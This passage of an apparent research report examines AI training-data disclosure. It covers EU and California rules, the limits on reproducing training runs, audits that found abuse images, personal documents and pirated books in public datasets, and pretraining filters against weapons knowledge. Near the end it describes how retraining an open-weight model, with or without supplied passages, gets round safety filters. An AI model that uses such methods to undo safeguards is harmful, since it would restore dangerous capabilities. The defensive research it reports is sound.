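The AI Office first used those powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, and 29 August fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The Commission confirmed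 the requests on 1 September without naming the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in the informal talks. MLex, a regulatory news service, gives the same figure for both sets combined and says the companies are in the US, Europe and Asia. If Mondaq's description is right, a laboratory that had published a vague summary and was talking to officials would not have received the AI Office's first requests about training data.

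The requests are a preliminary step, and there is little sign yet of what they have led to. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported in late November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, but these were about safety incidents. He also described an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, urging the EU to follow its requests with model evaluations, removal from the market and fines. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or an order over a training summary.

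Complaints may produce more cases. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can report a suspected breach, including a missing or inadequate summary. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. The tool could matter more for the accuracy of summaries, because employees are among the few people who know what a developer left out.

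### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on their websites, including "a high-level summary of the datasets" used. The law covers systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians.

California's law lists twelve things developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected. Some of these go further than the EU template, which doesn't require developers to name the owners of licensed data. But California provided no standard form, and it lets developers give the number of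 data points in general ranges. The law also sets no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to check the answers.

The resulting statements are mostly short and general. A developer can answer "yes" to the question about copyrighted material without naming any of it. An author learns very little from that answer, since almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general at the end of December 2025 to block the law. It argued that its choice of datasets and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets, so that forcing it to reveal them would amount to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

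In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described its concerns too generally. It hadn't shown, for instance, that it used datasets its competitors lacked or cleaned its datasets in an unusual way. xAI has published summaries in Europe, and the one for Grok 4.5 received a better grade for usefulness than those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

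### The reasons for withholding

The judge's distinction is useful beyond California. Some information about training data is expensive to produce and easy to copy. A commercial rival that read the proportions of Olmo 3's data mixture, for example, could skip most of the experiments Ai2 ran to find them. The identity of an unusual private archive could also be valuable, because competitors might approach the same seller. A company seems much less likely to lose anything by revealing which Common Crawl snapshots it used, because anyone can download all of them. A law could protect the mixture and still require developers to disclose the names and versions of public datasets. The EU template partly does this, but its 3% threshold lets developers withhold the names of small datasets that are just as public as the large ones.

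Developers also have legal reasons to say little. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta over LLaMA, and their complaint drew on Meta's paper, which had named Books3. A company that had used Books3 without saying so would have been harder to sue. Later that month Meta described Llama 2 without naming any datasets, although the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit was the reason. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became more secretive both to gain a competitive advantage and to avoid liability.

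It seems unfair for the most candid developer to attract the most lawsuits, especially while courts are still deciding what the law allows. But this is a better argument for requiring every developer to disclose than for letting them all stay silent, because a universal rule removes the disadvantage of disclosing first. One stated purpose of the EU summary is also to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so the possibility that it will do so is not a good objection to it.

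The practical burden is probably the weakest of the three reasons, at least for large companies. A developer can easily count how much text came from each domain if it kept each page's web address, which it would usually need anyway to filter out blocked sites. Older corpora may be harder to document, particularly if they passed through several companies or the staff who built them have left. The Commission allows gaps if developers explain them, which addresses this problem reasonably well. Developers may also worry that a detailed list would help attackers.

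### What a reader could do with a better summary

If OpenAI published its top domains tomorrow and a newspaper found its own on the list, the newspaper would still have little to act on. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. The newspaper would need to show that OpenAI collected its articles after the newspaper opted out, and a collection period of thirteen years wouldn't help it do that. It would also have to bring the case at its own expense, since the AI Office doesn't check individual works. The list would improve the newspaper's position only a little, so Orr's objection that disclosure gives people no way to contest a developer's choices has some force here.

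The Commission has been consulting on changes to copyright law that might make disclosure more useful. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists several of the options, including record-keeping duties, independent audits, obligations to disclose evidence in court, and a rebuttable presumption of use linked to the existing transparency duties. Under such a presumption, a court could assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. A vague summary, which at present mainly disadvantages its readers, would then become a risk for the company that wrote it. The consultation closed on 3 November, and the Commission says it doesn't yet favour any of the options.

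## Can a training run be repeated from a public description?

A public summary lists some of a model's training data but omits nearly everything else needed to train the model again. A team can use the summary to train a model of the same general kind, but it can't tell whether differences between the two models come from the data, the training settings or chance.

### What a repeat requires

A language model's weights start as random numbers. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each token, and adjusts every weight slightly. It does this hundreds of thousands of times. Each adjustment depends on the current batch and all the earlier adjustments, so repeating a run exactly requires the same batches in the same order.

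The table lists what determines the result and how much of it a developer must disclose under the EU template.

| Requirement | What it determines | In an EU public summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The text the model could learn from | Partly: names of large public datasets and the top crawled domains |
| Filters | Which documents survive, and in what form | Only measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
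| Mixture | How much of each source the model sees | No, only a broad size band for each medium |
| Order | Which documents share a batch, and when they appear | No |
| Code | How text becomes tokens, and how the model learns from them | No |
| Settings | Model size, batch size, and how far each adjustment moves the weights | No |
| Random seeds | The initial weights and the shuffling of the data | No |
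| Hardware and its software | How the processors round and add numbers | No |

A random seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, so the same code with the same seed makes the same "random" choices. On filters, Blankvoort and colleagues note that the template's section on data processing covers only limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content.

The order of the data is easy to overlook. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the Swiss Apertus models. The team's software used the complete list of datasets for each stage to plan which documents to sample. The team froze each list before the stage began, because adding a dataset partway through would have shifted the plan and made the run silently repeat or skip documents.

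### The number of corpora that fit "text from Common Crawl"

Suppose 100 Common Crawl snapshots exist, and a developer says only that it used "text from Common Crawl". The developer may or may not have used each snapshot, so each one doubles the number of possible combinations, giving 2^100, or about 10^30. Different ways of filtering the text would add more possibilities.

Meta disclosed that LLaMA's web pages came from five Common Crawl snapshots from between 2017 and 2020, but not which five. Common Crawl released about 45 snapshots in those years, so there are roughly 1.2 million possible sets of five. Meta could have specified the exact set by adding one line with the five snapshot identifiers.

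These numbers exaggerate the practical uncertainty. Many of the selections overlap heavily, and a model trained on 99 snapshots would probably behave much like one trained on all 100. A large developer may well have used every snapshot it could get. But if an author's deleted blog survives in only two old snapshots, the exact selection determines whether the blog could have been in the training data from those snapshots.

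### How much filtering changes the model

Two teams that start with the same Common Crawl snapshots can still end up with quite different models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DataComp-LM*. They collected 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text from every snapshot before 2023, then ran 416 experiments comparing models trained on different selections from that pool. For each model size, they kept the design, training code and settings the same and changed only the data.

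One set of experiments varied the examples used to teach a classifier to recognise good text. For each version of the classifier, the researchers kept the 10% of documents it rated highest and trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on them. They scored the models on 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The model scored 35.7 when the classifier had learned from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when the classifier had learned from instructions and answers written for chatbots, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. With the second classifier, keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7.

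Even the program used to extract text from web pages affected the score. A smaller model scored 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies, and 24.1 when trained on text that the researchers extracted from the same pages with Resiliparse. Ai2 also used Resiliparse for Olmo 3.

With about twice as much training, changes to the quality classifier raised the larger model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 35% to 44%. Guessing would score 25%, so the better filter nearly doubled the model's margin over chance. A developer could truthfully describe any of these corpora as "publicly available web data, filtered for quality".

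Li and colleagues also tested the proportions that Meta had published for LLaMA. They combined four differently filtered versions of Common Crawl with books, code, Wikipedia and other sources, each time using 67% web pages and 33% other sources. The resulting models scored between 25.7 and 29.9. Adding the other sources raised the score for three of the versions but lowered it for the best-filtered one. Meta's table of proportions is therefore not enough to predict even whether the extra sources improved the model.

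Some of the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance, since Li and colleagues say they couldn't sufficiently explore how much results vary between identical runs. A nine-point difference on MMLU seems too large for chance to explain.

More recent work shows that the contents of a corpus can depend heavily on the wording of a single rule. Like many developers, the Apertus team promises to respect website owners who opt out of crawling. Xu and colleagues considered how to apply this to MINT-1T, an open collection of images and text. One rule, based on which domains appear in an existing database of crawler permissions, would have discarded about 96% of the collection. The rule they use for text removes about 2%. A reader who knew only that the developer had "respected opt-outs" couldn't tell which of these corpora it had used.

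### RedPajama's attempt to rebuild LLaMA's data

The best-known attempt to rebuild a corpus from a published description began soon after Meta announced LLaMA. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group from the company Together AI and several universities tried to recreate all seven of Meta's data sources. Meta's description was better than any the largest developers publish today.

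The table compares the sizes of the LLaMA and RedPajama corpora. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) lists 63 billion tokens of books for LLaMA and 26 billion for RedPajama, but the LLaMA figure counts repeated passes over the same books. The estimates below correct for this by dividing each source's share of LLaMA's 1.4 trillion training tokens by the number of passes that Touvron and colleagues reported.

| Source | LLaMA, billion tokens (estimated) | RedPajama, billion tokens | What the RedPajama team guessed or changed |
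|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 | 878 | Snapshots, quality classifier and its cut-off |
| C4 | 198 | 175 | No guess reported |
| GitHub | 98 | 59 | Rules for removing low-quality files |
| Scientific papers | 33 | 28 | No guess reported |
| Books | 28 | 26 | Method of removing duplicates; Books3 later withdrawn |
| Stack Exchange | 27 | 20 | No guess reported |
| Wikipedia | 26 | 24 | Copy from March 2023 instead of summer 2022 |

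Most of the sizes are close, and the totals are about 1.26 and 1.21 trillion tokens. But this is weak evidence that the documents were the same, because the RedPajama team didn't know the cut-off for Meta's quality classifier and chose one that made the web portion about the right size.

The web pages themselves can't have matched closely. The team used one snapshot per year from 2019 to 2023. Meta's snapshots all dated from 2017 to 2020, so at most two of the team's five can be among them. Meta had also filtered pages with a classifier trained to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites, but didn't publish the classifier, so the team built its own from 300,000 cited pages.

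The team had no way to fill some other gaps. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier Ai2 corpus, lists what Meta's paper revealed about LLaMA's data. The entries for personal information and toxic text are both "N/A", so a team rebuilding LLaMA's corpus wouldn't know whether to remove either.

The group then trained its own models. Its 7-billion-weight model was trained on a trillion tokens, the same number as the smallest LLaMA model. It averaged 43.1 on HELM, a collection of 16 tests, while the LLaMA model averaged 47.2. Most of the gap came from tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. The two models did about equally well on tests where they write an answer.

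Both models averaged 68.8% on a second collection of eight tests, but this tie depends on LLaMA's score on a test of easy science questions. The RedPajama team measured that score at 52.5%, while Meta had reported 72.8% for the same model. If Meta's figure is right, LLaMA leads by about 2.5 points on average. LLaMA also scored almost six points higher on a test of everyday situations, so the models' abilities differed despite their equal averages.

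Weber and colleagues think both the data and the hardware contributed to the gap. They trained on a supercomputer whose older processors lacked the number format most developers now use, and they had to reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to 40% of Meta's. Their explanation is reasonable, but they couldn't measure how much each difference mattered. With Meta's corpus, they could have trained a second model on the same machine with the same settings and compared the two.

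Outsiders can't easily confirm Meta's published proportions either. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns common combinations of letters from a sample of text, and the order in which it learned them gives clues to what was in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applied this method to LLaMA's tokenizer and inferred a very different mix of sources from the one in Meta's table. The table could still be accurate, because Meta may have trained the tokenizer on a different mix of text from the one it used to train the model.

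Several developers, including Snowflake and Ai2, have used RedPajama to train new models. RedPajama isn't LLaMA's actual training data, but that hardly matters to people who want a good open corpus. It does matter to someone investigating LLaMA, who can't treat a document's presence in RedPajama as evidence that Meta used it.

### Datasets that disappear

A precise description can also stop being enough to repeat a run if the data is later changed or withdrawn. The RedPajama team originally included Books3 but removed it because of copyright problems, so anyone who downloads RedPajama today gets a different corpus from the one early users had. The Pile, which also contained Books3, went offline after similar criticism. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its replacement, the Common Pile, contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. This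 is much better for authors, but a researcher can't use it to repeat a run that used the Pile.

Many image datasets are especially hard to reproduce because their makers distribute links instead of pictures. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of more than five billion web addresses with captions. Anyone training on it has to download the images from the original websites. By then some sites have closed, some owners have deleted or replaced their pictures, and some servers block automated downloads. If, for illustration, 5% of the links failed each year, the list would lose about 700 million images in three years. Two teams that downloaded the dataset a year apart would therefore have different training data.

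A hash of each image could show that the image had changed since the original download, but it couldn't recover the original. Even careful developers have this problem. The Apertus team publishes the version of every dataset it used, but some of those datasets are lists of links, so the team had to download the images from the original addresses.

Common Crawl is more stable because it stores copies of the pages. The makers of image datasets could do the same, but publishing the copies might infringe copyright or expose private pictures. A developer could sensibly compromise by keeping its own copy, publishing the hashes, and letting auditors inspect the files under confidentiality. The public still couldn't repeat the run, but someone with access to the files might be able to.

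### Models released with their data

An open-data model avoids most of the guesswork that RedPajama required. The non-profit research group EleutherAI released an early example, Pythia, in 2023. It trained versions of many sizes on the same documents from the Pile, in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each. It also published tools for reconstructing the training batches.

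Researchers have since repeated some of this training in a project called PolyPythias. They trained five of the smaller model sizes nine more times each, with different random seeds. Most of the runs developed very similarly, though a few were outliers. This suggests that training on the same data usually produces models that behave alike even when their weights differ. But the largest of these models had only 410 million weights, and newer models go through many more stages of training.

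Olmo 3 came with its training data, code, checkpoints and training logs. Ettinger and colleagues count Apertus and Marin, a Stanford-led project, among the other models that are this open. The Marin team also publicly records its experiments as it runs them, including the failures. Hugging Face published the data mixture and training settings for SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights.

Apertus 1.5 came with its training code, checkpoints and a public list of dataset versions and licences. The AI Accountability Lab graded its EU summary B+ for transparency, slightly below the first Apertus summary, but anyone trying to repeat the run would rely on the dataset list instead of the summary. Instella-MoE is a newer example, trained on AMD processors. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's checkpoints, mixtures, settings and code enable others to reproduce every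 stage.

That claim is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a successful repeat by another team. Another team's attempt would also show whether the developer had forgotten to record anything. Runs like those in PolyPythias would be useful evidence for the newer models, ideally with some runs using the same seed and others using different seeds.

The Apertus team came close to such a test by accident. It abandoned its first attempt at the opening stage of training for the smaller 1.5 model because the model got worse at handling text. The engineers found that the run had silently left out the high-quality English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The data was spread across team members' personal directories with no single inventory, so the launch programs had found only part of it. The learning rate was also too high, so the missing data may explain only part of the decline. The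 team corrected both problems and started again.

The engineers had access to everything and still didn't know at first what their model was training on. A public summary written from their plans would have described data the model was never trained on. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a dataset list, even if they never publish it.

A training run can also differ from its plan in less dramatic ways. Near the end of training for the larger Apertus model, some of the smaller datasets ran out, and the data mixture drifted from its target. A useful record therefore has to draw on the training logs as well as the plan.

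### Cost and hardware

Developers could object that a full dataset list has little scientific value if nobody can afford to use it. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. At $2 per processor per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. A frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra surely costs far more, and few organisations would spend that much to obtain a model that already exists.

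The cost of computing is a strong argument against expecting universities to repeat frontier runs, but a weak one against keeping or disclosing the record, because audits and searches for planted text don't require a complete repeat. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so a public laboratory may later be able to afford a run that only a large company can afford today, provided that the data and the record survive.

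The other objection is that hardware prevents an exact repeat even with unlimited money. Computers round most of the numbers they store, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In a standard number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A training run divides its sums among many processors, which may add the parts in a different order each time. The tiny differences change the model's weights, which affect the next adjustment, so the weights of two runs gradually become more different.

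Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the results may still change with a different type of processor or a new version of the software. Long runs also rarely go to plan. Ai2 began pretraining its larger model on 512 processors, moved to 1,024 after about nine and a half days, and restarted after crashes. Someone who wanted identical weights would probably have to copy all of this.

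Repeating a training run can test whether the record of it is enough to produce a model that behaves like the original. If five repeats on the listed data score within one point of each other and the original scores six points higher, the list or the settings are probably incomplete. If the original falls within the normal spread, the record is good enough for the behaviour tested. Researchers need to know that spread before blaming hardware for a difference, and measuring it requires training on the same data several times.

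### Repeating part of a run

Training small models on the same data is much cheaper. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, using models of several sizes. The scores of models with about 400 million weights correlated with those of models with 6.9 billion at r = 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each small model took 26 H100 hours to train, or about $50 at Ai2's price, compared with 3,700 hours for each large one. For models with 1.4 billion weights, the correlation rose to 0.96 and the cost to about $500 each.

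A researcher with a developer's corpus could test many claims about it without training a frontier model. For instance, she could remove one source, train small models on the rest, and see whether they got worse at mathematics. Ai2 encourages such tests by releasing a 150-billion-token sample of its pretraining mixture. At the training speed Ai2 reports, training a model the size of its smaller Olmo 3 once through the sample would take roughly 5,400 processor hours and cost about $11,000.

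Small models are less reliable guides to other choices. The learning rate that harmed the first Apertus 1.5 run had looked better in small-scale tests. A small model could also lack behaviour that appears only in large models or only after a rare trigger. An average test score would be little help in determining whether a particular novel had been in the data.

An investigator can check the large model by repeating a short segment of its training. She starts from one checkpoint, feeds in the recorded batches in their original order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. She also needs the learning rate at that point and the optimizer state, the running averages that the software uses to calculate how far to move each weight. When the Apertus engineers spread their run across more machines, they took care to preserve this state because resetting it would have changed the course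 of the training.

Repeating a segment of 10 billion tokens would take about 1,400 processor hours and cost under $3,000 at the speed Ai2 reports for its larger model. The final weights probably wouldn't match the developer's checkpoint exactly, but they should be much closer to it than if the investigator had used different data. She could confirm this by running the segment again with some documents replaced, though replacing only a handful might have too small an effect to distinguish from rounding differences.

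A successful rerun of one segment supports the developer's record for that segment only. The developer could have trained on unlisted documents at another point, so the investigator should choose segments at random after the developer has finalized its record. Researchers have also developed this idea into formal proofs about training.

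## How reliable are statements that harmful or unlawful material was removed?

In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it screened the training data for illegal content and filtered it to reduce personal information. OpenAI gives no figures for how much it found or may have missed, and outsiders can't inspect the data. Outsiders have examined two large public image datasets whose makers had also filtered them for harmful material, and both still contained some.

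### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, a list of image links and captions, from Common Crawl. LAION (2023) said it had used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before releasing its datasets. But 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* that LAION's leaders had known since at least 2021 that child abuse images might get through. A message from LAION's public chat, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, read "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

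David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the dataset in September 2023 after a tip-off. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel didn't need LAION's permission, because anyone could download the links and captions. But most American institutions can't legally view child abuse images, even to confirm what they are, so he had to search without looking at the pictures.

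Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, started with images that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, stays similar when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. He also searched for exact copies and for pictures that closely resembled those already found. He identified 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008.

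LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it compared the hashes of its images and links with a list from Thiel and 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that experts had confirmed. LAION didn't have to open any of the images because it had already calculated their hashes in early 2023 for a study of data poisoning, and the clean-up would have been much harder without them.

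LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images, and thinks many of the links were already dead. This bound covers only material that its partners had listed. The comparison couldn't catch images nobody had reported or, because LAION matched exact copies, known images that a website had resized. To reduce this risk, LAION also removed images that its classifier rated as very likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. That came to 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, nearly all of them presumably legal.

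LAION now accepts that filters alone aren't reliable enough. It describes the new version as free of links to suspected material "known to our partner organizations" as of July 2024. This claim is narrower than the one about rigorous filters but more useful, because readers can tell which lists LAION used and when.

Cleaning the dataset didn't change models already trained on it. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel searched LAION's list, not Stability AI's filtered copy, so his results couldn't show how many of the images the company had filtered out.

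### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers released it in April 2023 after removing images and text that their filters rated as unsafe. They also ran a face detector, and the download program blurs the faces that the detector found. They warned that the dataset very probably still contained sensitive data. In their test, the detector found about 91% of faces, so readers could have predicted that it would miss many in a dataset this large.

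Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked how well these measures had worked. In April 2025 they tried to download a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, but about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read any text in the images and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. The software raised many false alarms, so they inspected the flagged images themselves and found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates.

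They also searched for job applications by keyword and could download 3,634 of the resulting images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team counted a résumé only if at least three details matched a real person's online presence, such as a LinkedIn profile. This left 168, from which they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, because the team would have missed résumés without the chosen keywords and those of people with no public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicants' children.

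Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million faces. Of 139 pictures of people whose captions or text gave a full name and a religion, race or sexual orientation, 20 had no blurring. Anyone downloading the dataset can also turn off the blurring.

A random sample was enough to reveal these problems because they were fairly common. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find the images Thiel was looking for, because a random 0.1% of LAION-5B would contain about two of the 2,236 links that LAION later removed.

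Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. Hong and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had trained any popular commercial models on CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

### Pirated books

Books3 was easier to search because it was text. The programmer Shawn Presser assembled it in 2020 from about 197,000 books on Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated copies. He didn't claim to have removed copyrighted works.

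In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner downloaded the text and extracted the books' ISBNs, which identify editions. He reported in The Atlantic that he had identified more than 170,000 titles, and the magazine then published a search tool so authors could look for their own. As with LAION-5B and CommonPool, outsiders could examine the dataset because anyone could obtain it.

Authors had to sue to learn much about the books held by Anthropic and Meta. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Authors brought *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2024, and the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, along with at least five million books from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Both sites are shadow libraries, which distribute pirated books and papers. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions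 of printed books.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, a US exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy its copies of the shadow-library files, but this doesn't affect models it had already trained.

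Alsup also found that Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding not to use them for training. An author who finds her novel on the list of downloaded books therefore knows that Anthropic had a copy, but not which Claude models, if any, were trained on it. To find that out, she would need a record of each model's training data.

Evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by Sarah Silverman and other authors in 2023, shows that "publicly available" data may include pirated books. In messages released in early 2025, Meta employees discussed whether to download Library Genesis, and some worried that it was illegal. The authors' lawyers said in court filings that Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes from shadow libraries through a site called Anna's Archive. They also alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from the books. If so, Meta's processing made the books harder to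 recognise but left them in the corpus. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their work.

Without a clue like the mention of Books3 in Meta's paper, an author may never have enough evidence to file the lawsuit that would give her access to the rest of the evidence. Court rules for inspecting training data also limit what she can tell the public about the data.

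### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Even an honest developer with a good filter will usually miss some of the material it is meant to remove. Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents leaves 5,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it discards about 100 million of them, so fewer than one in a thousand discarded documents is hazardous.

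The developer could run a second filter on everything the first one flagged and restore whatever the second does not flag. If the second has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the developer loses about a million harmless documents instead of 100 million. But it also restores 4,750 hazardous ones, bringing the total left in the corpus to 9,750. The developer could truthfully describe this as a more accurate, two-stage process, although it leaves almost twice as much hazardous material as the first filter alone.

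An auditor reading documents at random would struggle to notice the difference. After the first filter, about one in two million remaining documents is hazardous, so she would have to read around six million for a 95% chance of finding one. Searching for particular terms or known files, as Thiel did, would work better, but it only finds the kinds of material she thinks to look for.

Whether 5,000 documents matter depends on what they are. Possessing even one child abuse image is illegal, and a single pirated copy of a novel is enough to concern its author. But a model might learn very little from a few thousand virology papers among 10 billion documents. Filtering could therefore substantially reduce a model's dangerous knowledge even if it misses some documents. Researchers have tested this by training models with and without the material.

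### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the most detailed public experiment of this kind. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, so they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive topics. Their stricter filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. Most of the deleted text was probably ordinary biology and medicine.

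They also built a more selective filter, in which a small classifier rechecked the suspect documents. They used it only in the last part of training, on 50 billion tokens of specially chosen data, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so the extra computing is a weak excuse for not filtering.

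The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could contribute to weapons but is safe to publish. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model doesn't see the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge outside biology.

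Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it, which usually undoes the developer's safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text like what they had removed. The models were still far more resistant to learning it than models with other safeguards. This is good evidence that the filter had kept most of the knowledge out, because a model that has the knowledge but was trained not to use it tends to recover it quickly.

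The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given the relevant passage, for example from a web search. One of the other safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead researcher worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he expects it to become less effective as models improve.

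In August 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on a wider range of weapons knowledge in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They scored every document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. That calculation is fair, but a customer who read only "33%" might not realise that two thirds of the margin remained.

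Chen and colleagues' experience with a different filter is a good reason not to trust accuracy figures from a laboratory test, or to choose a filter by them. They had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they used Claude to write harmful and harmless ones, and tested several classifiers on these. The best scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is harmful. But when they added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered model. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

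A newer approach removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for large developers, though the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

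O'Brien's and Chen's teams published enough about their methods for readers to judge the results. Companies publish far less about the models they sell or release. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and had reused CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this passage. The passage is more specific than the summary for Astra because it names a subject and a filter, but it doesn't include the number of documents removed or an estimate of how many the filter missed.

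O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much, or how they had measured success. Stella Biderman, one of the team, told Fortune that large companies could easily do this work, "and who knows if they do it".

OpenAI also deliberately trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and reported that this version still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. For someone worried about weapons, this is more useful evidence than the statement about filtering, although it doesn't show which documents OpenAI removed.

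### Not training for a skill

A statement about what a developer trained a model to do doesn't show what it removed from the corpus, though the two are easy to confuse. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. This suggests that Anthropic didn't set out to give the model practice at, say, breaking into computers, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it removed security manuals, reports of software flaws or attack code from the pretraining data.

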